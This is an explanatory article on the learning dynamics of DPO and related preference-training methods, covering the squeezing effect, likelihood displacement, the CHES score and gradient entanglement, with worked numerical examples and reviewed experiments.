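The experiment also largely leaves open Razin and colleagues' main question, whether the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the published plots show the overall shape of the distributions. Random sequences contain no consistent preference to learn, so a better test would use pairs in which the same kinds of answer are always preferred and track the probability of those answers.

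### How the squeeze reaches other prompts

Other prompts share the read-out matrix, so a squeeze after one prompt can also change the predictions after another. The similarity term K carries this change. With frozen features, the model is a linear classifier, so K is the inner product of the two feature vectors times the identity matrix. A push down at a context with features h therefore changes the logits at another context, with features h′, by

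η · (h·h′) · (p − e_y),

where p is still the prediction at the context we trained on. Ren concludes that the effect on another example depends on the severity of the original squeeze, the similarity between the examples, and the model's current confidence on the observed example.

The formula shows which output gains. Suppose the other prompt is "The animal on the windowsill was purring. It was a", and h·h′ is half of ‖h‖². Pushing "puppy" down after the prompt about the sister's pet then has half the original effect on each logit:

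| | dog | cat | fish | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.045 | −0.495 |
| Probability after | 0.126 | 0.832 | 0.037 | 0.005 |

At the second prompt, "dog" gains probability even though "cat" is by far the most likely token. The step has raised the token that was most likely at the first prompt, and the distribution at the second has become slightly flatter. Ren expects widespread squeezing to make the model's predictions more peaked overall, but in this model that happens only when the prompts favour the same outputs. Tokens that are likely in many contexts, such as common function words, would probably gain most consistently.

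A negative h·h′ would reverse the changes. Razin and colleagues found that h·h′ was almost always positive for prompts from the same dataset. In one set of prompts asking whether the ends justify the means, it was positive for every pair in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. A squeeze on one prompt therefore usually shifts predictions on similar prompts in the same direction.

Only the uncancelled part of the squeeze can spread in this way. If the push up and the push down share a context and have equal strength, the logits on another prompt change by η · (h·h′) · (e_preferred − e_rejected). This raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, without adding a push toward the leading output.

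### When the features can change

Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features as well as the read-out matrix. Ren introduces his analysis as an unconstrained feature model, a simplification in which each context has its own trainable feature vector, but then freezes the vectors. Some parts of the account survive without this restriction:

| Claim | Does it need frozen features? |
|---|---|
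| The gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y | No, it follows from softmax and cross-entropy |
| The penalised output becomes less likely | No, if the step is small enough and its gradient isn't zero |
| The leading output becomes more likely | Yes |
| The p terms cancel for equal pushes in one context | No |
| The preferred output can't become less likely in that case | Yes |
| The squeeze reaches other prompts as a scaled copy of p − e_y | Yes |

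The difference arises because K is no longer a multiple of the identity matrix when the features can change. Pushing one token's logit then also moves the logits of tokens that depend on the features in a similar way, as "dog" and "puppy" probably do.

Suppose K has a value of 0.9 between "dog" and "puppy", 1 between each token and itself, and 0 elsewhere. With a learning rate of 1, pushing "puppy" down changes the logit of "dog" by 0.70 − 0.9 · 0.99 = −0.19, instead of +0.70. The logits of "cat" and "fish" still rise by 0.20 and 0.09. The probability of "dog" falls from 0.70 to 0.62, while "cat" rises to 0.26 and "fish" to 0.11. Moving the features has reversed the squeeze, even though "dog" was the leading output and "puppy" was very unlikely.

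Whether the squeeze appears in a trained language model therefore depends on how closely the penalised and leading tokens are linked. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simple model, with a negative learning rate for rejected answers, and argues that the model is relevant in practice because several of the patterns it produces also appear in language-model fine-tuning. The paper cites Ren and Sutherland for the claim that the simple model reproduces the squeezing effect, so it does not independently confirm that the frozen-feature calculation describes larger models.

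## The squeezing effect in Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pushes the probability of a preferred answer up and that of a rejected answer down in the same step, so every update contains a negative gradient. Developers usually run DPO after supervised fine-tuning and keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a reference. The amount of squeezing depends on how strongly DPO still pushes down a rejected answer that is already unlikely.

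### The loss and its two prediction gaps

Let π be the model in training, π_ref the reference, y⁺ the preferred answer to a prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin M measures how far the two answers have moved apart since the start of DPO:

M = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The loss for the pair is

L = −log a, with a = σ(β · M) and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. At the start the model equals its reference, so M is 0, a is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. As the margin grows, a approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero.

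The slope of the loss with respect to M is −β(1 − a). The margin depends on the logits at each position of the preferred answer through the log-probability of the token there, and the gradient of that log-probability is e_y⁺ − p⁺, where p⁺ is the prediction at that position. The rejected answer enters the margin with a minus sign. The chain rule then gives Ren and Sutherland's two prediction gaps:

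G⁺ = β(1 − a) · (p⁺ − e_y⁺)

G⁻ = β(1 − a) · (p⁻ − e_y⁻).

The one-step formula subtracts the second from the first. At position k of an observed answer,

change in log p ≈ −η · A_k · [Σ K⁺ · G⁺ − Σ K⁻ · G⁻],

where K⁺ and K⁻ are the similarities between the observed position and each position of the preferred and the rejected answer. Apart from the factor β(1 − a), this is a supervised step on the preferred answer combined with a negative gradient on the rejected one.

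The factor is the only brake in the loss. The table shows its size for two values of β:

| Margin M | β(1 − a) with β = 0.1 | β(1 − a) with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

With a larger β, the gradient starts larger and shrinks toward zero sooner. This fits β's purpose in DPO of keeping the model close to the reference model.

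### Why the brake may be too weak

At a margin of 10, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 22,000, but with β = 0.1 the push still has 54% of its initial strength. The margin adds up changes over whole answers, so for 100-token answers it reaches 10 with an average change of only 0.1 per token.

Another problem is that the brake depends on how far the two answers have moved apart since the start of training, not on how unlikely the rejected answer is. The margin therefore starts at 0 even if the rejected answer is already very unlikely. If one of its tokens has a probability of 0.00001, the first step pushes that token down with almost the full available force, though its probability is already close to 0.

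The same factor scales the update for every token in a pair of answers. Ren and Sutherland describe a as the margin for a single token, but in the loss above it is computed from the two complete answers. Even for a token that already has very low probability, the factor therefore stays large until the whole pair is well separated.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that process images and text, locates the problem in pairs with a between about 0.8 and 0.99. The paper argues that the rejected answer in such a pair is already easy to dismiss, but that the remaining push can still do damage, especially when β is large. For a fixed β, the push across this range falls from 40% to 2% of its initial strength. A push near 2% is harmless in most single steps, so the argument depends on the push accumulating over many pairs and several passes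 through the data.

### What happens to the probabilities

Ren and Sutherland ran off-policy DPO with the same two preference datasets and prepared answers as in their supervised experiments. The gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as the loss requires, but after a while both kinds of answer became less likely. In several models, the probability of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell, always more slowly than that of the rejected answers.

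The probabilities of ChatGPT's rewrites followed those of the answers they resembled. Rewrites of the preferred answers fell faster than the preferred answers, which training pushed up directly. Rewrites of the rejected answers fell more slowly than the rejected answers, but faster than rewrites of the preferred ones. Influence between similar answers explains this order well, but it doesn't explain why all the probabilities fell.

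The probability of unrelated text also fell, and much faster than during supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Ren and Sutherland think most of this text is too different from the rejected answers for them to have lowered its probability so quickly, and they suggest squeezing as the cause. To see where the probability went, they used teacher forcing on the preferred answer and added up the log probabilities of the most likely token at each position.

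This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger increase than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the preferred answers. If the answers had 100 tokens, the highest token probability at a typical position would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

The sequence is a measure of how peaked the predictions are, not a text that the model would write. Each token follows the dataset's words instead of the tokens chosen before it, and the choice of token can change during training. The contexts come from the preferred answer, whereas the negative gradient acts in the rejected answer's contexts, so the rise fits squeezing only if the effect carries over to the preferred answer's contexts. Measuring the same total along the rejected answers would test whether squeezing occurs in their contexts.

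Varying the amount of supervised fine-tuning before DPO gives some further support. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten epochs of fine-tuning, and most answers lost probability faster when the model had been fine-tuned for longer. They attribute this to fine-tuning making the predictions more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, both of which should strengthen the squeezing effect. But ten epochs of fine-tuning also change much else in a model, including the similarities between answers.

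Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same combination on held-out data, though with a smaller rise for the most likely tokens. In Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while the total for the most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The change in preferred answers varied widely by model and dataset. On Anthropic-HH, they fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Model size alone can't explain this variation, since both models have about 7 billion parameters.

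### Three forces on a preferred answer

In Ren and Sutherland's account, three things affect the probability of a preferred answer: the increase from training on that answer, the influence of training on similar answers, and the squeezing effect. Training on preferred answers to related prompts tends to raise the probability, while pushing down the rejected answer to the same prompt tends to lower it, because the two answers often share wording and subject.

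The squeeze comes from all the rejected answers together, and its effect on a preferred answer varies from token to token. Suppose that 80 of the answer's 100 tokens are the model's first choice and each gains 0.1 in log-probability, while the other 20 each lose 1. The answer's total log-probability falls by 12, even though most of its tokens have become more likely.

This balance can explain a rise followed by a fall, because the push up fades as the model learns the preferred answer, while the push down on an unlikely token stays strong. The factor β(1 − a) can't explain this by itself, since it weakens both pushes of a pair equally. Within a pair, the squeeze acts only where the two answers have different contexts, because of the cancellation that Razin and colleagues pointed out.

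### Repetitive output

Squeezing raises the probability of tokens the model already favoured, whether or not they belong to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland connect this with degeneration, the tendency of language models to repeat the same phrases, which Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. When predictions are strongly peaked, sampling nearly always picks the most likely token. If the most likely continuation of a phrase is the same phrase again, the model is unlikely to stop repeating it.

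The risk grows if developers train a model repeatedly on its own output, since each round would start from the tendencies the previous round strengthened. Ren and Sutherland say this could happen in methods where a model judges its own answers, or where DPO alternates with fresh sampling.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" reports degenerate answers in its models after DPO, and fewer of them after steps to reduce squeezing, but it doesn't give a count. A direct test would measure the rate of repeated phrases during training and check whether it rises with the most-likely-token total. Without that test, the link between squeezing and degenerate answers is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that both occur in the same runs.

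### Training on both answers first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by changing only the supervised stage. They trained the baseline model on the preferred answers for two epochs, and the extended model on both the preferred and the rejected answers. They then ran identical DPO on both models.

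The learning curves changed as predicted. Other answers lost probability more slowly in the extended model than in the baseline. The extended model's total probability for the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO, when the rejected answers were themselves near the peak of the distribution, and was still clearly below the baseline's at the end.

Ren and Sutherland then sampled answers to 1,000 test questions from each version of Qwen1.5-1.8B and asked two other language models to choose between them. The figures are the extended model's win rates:

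| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After four epochs of DPO, both judges preferred it, though they disagreed about the size of its advantage. With about 1,000 comparisons, chance would move a win rate by around 0.016, so the 0.52 that Claude gave it after two epochs is hardly distinguishable from a tie, while the 0.60 after four epochs is well above 0.5.

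These comparisons left out degenerate answers, so the win rates don't reflect any advantage from reducing repetition, the most visible harm that squeezing is supposed to cause. They show that the extended model's remaining answers were better, but this could have other causes, such as its training on twice as many answers before DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi's replication is less encouraging. Training Pythia-410M on both answers first did not stop the preferred answers from falling. They fell by 12.20, compared with 11.90 under ordinary DPO. Unrelated answers fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but the margin between preferred and rejected answers was also smaller, at 8.86 instead of 14.45. For each unit of margin, unrelated answers fell by 2.3 with the extended method and 1.9 without it. In this model, the smaller drop in unrelated answers may simply reflect less preference learning.

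The remedy also carries a risk that Ren and Sutherland don't discuss. They justify training on rejected answers by noting that many are reasonable replies, and they expect DPO to lower the probability of these answers strongly enough afterwards. If a rejected answer gives instructions for making a weapon, the first stage teaches the model to write them.

DPO would not necessarily undo this. Its margin is measured relative to the fine-tuned reference model, which has already learned the harmful answer. If the first stage raises that answer's log-probability by 40 and DPO lowers it by 25, the pair can look well separated even though the answer's log-probability is still 15 higher than it was originally. The first stage could also raise the probability of similar harmful answers to prompts that never appear in the DPO data. Developers could leave harmful rejected answers out of the supervised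 stage, but those pairs would then lose the protection against squeezing.

### Sampling the answers from the model

On-policy training has much the same effect without training the model on bad answers first. The current model writes both answers, so the negative gradient usually acts where the model's probability is already high. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason other researchers found on-policy DPO better than off-policy DPO. They did not run on-policy DPO themselves, because its answers change from round to round and are hard to track with a fixed set of prepared answers.

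Sampling also limits how often the push occurs. Take the four-token example from the previous section, in which "dog", "cat", "fish" and "puppy" have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose training samples one token from the model and pushes it down with s = 1 if it is wrong. The table compares the average change in each logit with the change from a fixed dataset that always supplies "puppy" as the rejected token:

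| | dog | cat | fish | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, "puppy" rejected | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Sampled, only "puppy" is wrong | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| Sampled, only "dog" is wrong | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

When only "puppy" is wrong, the average push is a hundred times weaker with sampling than with the fixed dataset, because the model writes "puppy" once in a hundred attempts. With sampling, the push weakens further as "puppy" becomes rarer, while with the fixed dataset it stays at nearly full strength.

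When the model's top prediction is wrong, the distribution becomes flatter, which is the opposite of squeezing. Applying the average changes in the last row lowers "dog" from 0.70 to 0.63, raises "cat" to 0.25 and "fish" to 0.11, and raises "puppy" slightly. Despite the flattening, "cat" still rises a little relative to "fish".

This agrees with a result that would otherwise seem to contradict Ren and Sutherland. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems using only negative updates on the models' own wrong answers. They report that this preserved the diversity of the answers, and that the models solved more problems than before, even when allowed many attempts at each. Whether a negative gradient narrows a model's output therefore depends on how likely the penalised output is.

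The two settings also differ in their negative examples. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is verifiably wrong, while a rejected answer in preference data may be only slightly worse than the preferred one. Sampling doesn't exclude all unlikely tokens, though. A long answer can easily contain a few tokens with a probability below 0.01, and a negative update on the whole answer pushes those down too. The protection also depends on fresh samples, because the model changes during training.

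### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

Another approach keeps the fixed dataset but weakens the negative gradient when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a gate,

g = σ(α · (s − τ)),

where s summarises the current probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. In one version, s is their geometric mean. With the default values α = 50 and τ = 0.10, a mean probability of 0.15 gives a gate of 0.92, and a mean of 0.05 gives 0.08. In the other version, s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can activate the gate even if the rest are likely. Its defaults are milder, and the gate never falls below 0.44.

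The gate also keeps the effective margin smaller by reducing the rejected answer's contribution, so a grows more slowly and the factor β(1 − a) stays larger. Training therefore pushes the preferred answer up for longer.

Mouiche and Bahi measure squeezing directly, by tracking preferred and unrelated answers as well as the margin. The table gives the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. It includes IPO, a loss similar to DPO's but with a finite target for the margin:

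| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Some of the improvement over DPO must come from stopping at a smaller margin, since IPO has no gate and still achieves much of it. But gated DPO with the geometric mean reached the same margin as IPO with less than a fifth of the loss on unrelated answers. This is good evidence that it matters which negative updates a method weakens.

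With gating, the preferred answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that gating improves the answers is weaker. Gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons with their baselines, as judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. If each prompt were used for one comparison, chance would move each win rate by about nine points. All 32 win rates were above 50%, but that is weaker evidence if the same few prompts favoured the gated models every time.

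Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed nearly the same idea for models that process images and text. Their cooling weight is

w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ),

and it also multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin. They combine it with mostly on-policy rejected answers and a modified supervised stage, so their method acts on squeezing in several ways at once.

The supervised stage doesn't match its description. Zhang and colleagues want it to keep rejected answers from becoming too unlikely, but the penalty in their formula is

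λ · ReLU(C + log π(y⁻|x)),

averaged over a batch. It is positive only when the rejected answer is more likely than a threshold, and minimising it pushes that answer down. As written, the penalty sets a ceiling on the rejected answer's probability instead of a floor. It is still gentler than an unlimited negative gradient, because it stops once the answer is below the threshold.

Their main results are benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged over five runs. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption matches human-written ones. DPO scored 136.9 and supervised fine-tuning 136.5. On MMMU, a set of questions that combine images and text, its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

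Such gains can't show that squeezing decreased, because any part of the method could have improved the captions. Zhang and colleagues report that captions kept a higher entropy, meaning less peaked predictions, in the modified supervised stage, but this was before the preference stage began. They also report, from tests that removed parts of the method, that the cooling weight was the main source of the improvement. This supports the idea that unlikely rejected answers do harm in DPO, though not necessarily by squeezing.

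### Changing the step through curvature

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the same loss but changes how the optimiser uses it to compute each step. In sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the optimiser first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original parameters and takes its step with that gradient. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the parameters shift a little.

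The paper analyses SAM in the model with frozen features. It splits the prediction gap p − e_y into components along the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. One step multiplies the component with curvature λ by approximately

1 − ημ · (λ + ρλ²),

where μ is the squared length of the feature vector and ρ sets the size of SAM's trial move. For an ordinary step η is positive, so the factor is below 1 and the gap shrinks. For a negative gradient η is negative and the gap grows, fastest where λ is large. Those directions mostly shift probability among the likely outputs, for example from "cat" to "dog".

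A negative ρ slows that growth. With ρ = −0.5, the growth is 20% slower in a direction where the curvature is 0.4 and 5% slower where it is 0.1. SAM therefore acts most strongly on the largest shifts. Ordinary SAM on the DPO loss should give ρ the right sign for both answers, because that loss already reverses the sign of the rejected answer's term.

SAM normally almost doubles the compute needed for training, since it needs a second gradient. The paper avoids most of this extra compute by making the trial move only in the output layer. The theory suggests this is enough, because in the frozen-feature model the curvature acts entirely through the logits.

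The paper measures probabilities as well as benchmark performance. In an artificial problem with three classes, it trained a model on one class and then applied a negative gradient to another. Only the first class gained probability, as squeezing predicts. A negative ρ reduced the effect, and a positive ρ increased it. The paper then tracked the probabilities of answers during DPO in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. With SAM, the preferred answers became more likely, the probability of the rejected answers fell more slowly, and the model's most confident answers stopped gaining probability.

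These curves fit the theory, but they come from two training runs in which the features were trainable, a case the theory doesn't cover. The paper treats squeezing and a fall in the preferred answer's probability as the same phenomenon, although that probability can fall for other reasons. The curve for the most confident answers is therefore the best evidence of the three that SAM reduced squeezing itself. The paper also reports consistent benchmark improvements for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT, which show that the method is useful but not why it works.

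## Likelihood displacement, when the preferred answer becomes less likely

A preference loss like DPO's depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, the gap grows by 10 and the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. For a single pair, it occurs when the log-probability of that pair's preferred answer falls.

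### How displacement differs from squeezing

Likelihood displacement is a drop in the preferred answer's probability, while squeezing is a mechanism that moves probability to the most likely output. Either can occur without the other, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as the same phenomenon.

In the earlier four-token example, pushing down "puppy" raised the probability of "dog" from 0.70 to 0.80. If "dog" is the preferred answer, squeezing has made it more likely, so there is no displacement. But Razin and colleagues found, in an experiment with one-token answers, that a preferred answer can lose probability even when it is already the most likely output. Squeezing can't explain this, because it would have raised that answer's probability.

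### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

Their prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single random prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

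| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, and several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes" and "Yeah" |
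| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The probability went to harmless variants of the preferred token when the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, multi-token answers or the supervised stage before DPO. None of these is necessary, since an 8-billion-parameter model showed displacement when trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the results were similar without the supervised stage.

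Both pushes act in the same context here, so the squeeze cancels, and the drop in the preferred token's probability must come from changes in the features. Let w be a token's row in the read-out matrix, with w⁺ for the preferred token and w⁻ for the dispreferred one. The step moves the feature vector h in the direction w⁺ − w⁻, which widens the gap between the two tokens' logits. It also raises the logit of every other token whose w points in that direction, whatever the token means.

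Suppose a model can answer with only three tokens, and each logit is a fixed number plus the token's weight times one trainable feature, which measures agreement and starts at 0. "Yes" has a weight of +1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. The quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to increase the feature, because "No" is the less negative of the two. If a large step increases it by 1, the results are:

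| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Probability after | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

"No" is now 43 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, so the loss has gone down. But most of the probability has moved to "Yes". Subtracting two similar vectors removes what they have in common, which here is the meaning of disagreement.

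Training on other preference pairs can make the preferred answer even less likely. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how a second pair, from a different prompt, changes the probability of the first pair's preferred token. If the two prompts have similar features, the second pair lowers that probability when its rejected token is the same token. It can also lower it when neither of its tokens is related to the preferred one. For example, training on "cat" over "fish" after one prompt lowers "dog" after a similar prompt where "cat" is more likely than "fish", because raising "cat" then takes more probability from other tokens than lowering "fish" frees.

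### Hidden embeddings and the CHES score

In longer answers, each position has its own feature vector, which Razin and colleagues call a hidden embedding. Their theorem adds up the influence of every position in both answers on the log-probability of the preferred answer. Position j of the rejected answer changes the log-probability at position k of the preferred answer by an amount proportional to

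−α · (h⁺ₖ · h⁻ⱼ), where α = (e_y⁺ − p⁺) · (e_y⁻ − p⁻).

The coefficient α is the inner product of the prediction gaps at the two positions and lies between −2 and 2. The positions of the preferred answer influence one another in the same way, but with the opposite sign. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

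CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ is the sum of the feature vectors over the preferred answer and H⁻ is the sum over the rejected answer. If H⁺ is (2, 0) and H⁻ is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If H⁻ is (1, 3), it is 2 − 4 = −2. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took a subset of 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from lowest to highest. They then ran DPO on each subset separately. In all three models, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred answers became more likely in the subsets with low scores and much less likely in those with high scores. Two other measures, the number of edits that separate the answers and the similarity of their final feature vectors, did not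 predict displacement.

The plain CHES score also partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between answers' feature vectors were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. Ranking pairs by length difference alone would be a useful control, since a longer rejected answer also contains more tokens for DPO to push down.

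### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two safety-trained models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred answers. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. Training used 85% of the prompts.

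After DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability to answers that complied.

Filtering by CHES prevented the fall. For this they used a version of the score that removes the effect of length, by dividing H⁺ and H⁻ by the number of tokens in each answer:

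CHES (length-normalised) = (H⁺/L⁺) · (H⁻/L⁻) − ‖H⁺/L⁺‖².

DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised term for the preferred answer to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement, since a model can also refuse harmless requests.

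The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or both were compliant. Razin and colleagues trained on each type of pair separately, and refusal rates fell both times. This is good evidence that similar pairs caused the damage. CHES may not be needed to find them, though, because the judge's labels already identify the pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The score would be more useful for data without such labels.

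### Separating similarity from squeezing

The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Squeezing | Similar features |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful rejected answers | Unlikely ones | Ones similar to the preferred answer |
| Where the probability goes | To the most likely output in the rejected answer's context | For one-token answers, to tokens aligned with w⁺ − w⁻ |
| Sampling both answers from the model | Usually helps | Can hurt, if the two samples are alike |

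The refusal experiment supports the similarity explanation on the last point, because the models wrote both answers themselves. DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. But a long sampled answer can contain a few unlikely tokens, so the experiment doesn't rule out some squeezing.

For longer answers, the accounts overlap more than Razin and colleagues' criticism of squeezing suggests. Their proof that displacement can't happen with frozen features covers only one-token answers. The terms behind CHES come from training the read-out matrix, so they would be present even if the features were frozen. When the preferred and rejected tokens at two positions differ, the coefficient expands to

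α = p⁺ · p⁻ − p⁻(y⁺) − p⁺(y⁻).

The product p⁺ · p⁻ is large when both contexts favour the same tokens. If both give the same leading token a probability of 0.8 and give y⁺ and y⁻ only 0.01 each, α is about 0.62. The negative gradient then raises the leading token's probability in the preferred token's context, which lowers the preferred token's probability. This is squeezing that acts across contexts. CHES sets every α to 1, which leaves this information out of the score, so its success shows that similarity matters but doesn't rule out a role for squeezing.

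An experiment could test whether squeezing or similarity is the main cause by using four sets of preference pairs, in which the rejected answer is either likely or unlikely and either similar or dissimilar to the preferred one, with all answers the same length. If squeezing is the main cause, the preferred answer's probability should fall most when the rejected answer is unlikely, even if the two are dissimilar, and the most likely token should gain probability in the rejected answer's contexts. If similarity is the main cause, the preferred answer's probability should fall when the two answers are similar, even if the rejected one is likely.

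### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a more general condition for displacement. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. To first order, one DPO step changes these log-probabilities by

preferred: C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: C · (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²),

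where C is positive. Each change depends on both gradients, which is why they call the effect gradient entanglement. The margin can't shrink, but three outcomes are possible:

| Size of g⁺ · g⁻ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Between ‖g⁺‖² and a larger ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls more |
| Between ‖g⁻‖² and a larger ‖g⁺‖² | Rises more | Rises |

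Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 3 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, so their inner product is 1.5. The preferred answer then changes by C · (1 − 1.5) = −0.5C and the rejected one by C · (1.5 − 9) = −7.5C. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient was often the longer one, which would explain why both answers usually fall. Both can also rise, which matters for safety training because a harmful rejected answer can become more likely while the loss goes down.

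This account applies to any network and includes the other two, since the inner product g⁺ · g⁻ adds up the influence between all pairs of positions. Because it uses only this total, it explains less than they do. It gives the condition under which the preferred answer becomes less likely, but doesn't identify which other answers become more likely.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for the tokens that make the inner product large. They trained GPT-2 small to prefer the correct sentiment label for a short statement. In one dataset, each answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, the same words followed the label in both answers, as in "Positive sentiment". The preferred answer became more likely in the single-word dataset and less likely in the others, with a larger drop when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in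 opposing directions, while those for identical tokens were often closely aligned.

When a word appears in both answers after nearly the same context, training on the preferred answer raises its probability and training on the rejected answer lowers it. If the word is less likely in the rejected answer, its prediction gap is larger there, and the net effect is to lower its probability. The measurements don't fully support the condition, however, because in the datasets with shared endings, the gradients met the condition for the preferred answers to become more likely, yet they became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may have been too loose.

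Their single-word result also differs from that of Razin and colleagues, who found that the preferred answer became less likely when answers were one token long. The two studies used different tokens, and GPT-2 trained on many statements with both labels, while Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time. One-token answers therefore have no typical outcome, and the result depends on how the model represents the particular tokens.

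Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm before subtracting. To first order, the preferred answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to ‖g⁺‖ · (1 − cosine), which can't be negative. In the numerical example, it would rise. They also suggest learning which tokens distinguish the two answers and comparing only those in the loss.

### Lazy displacement in reinforcement learning

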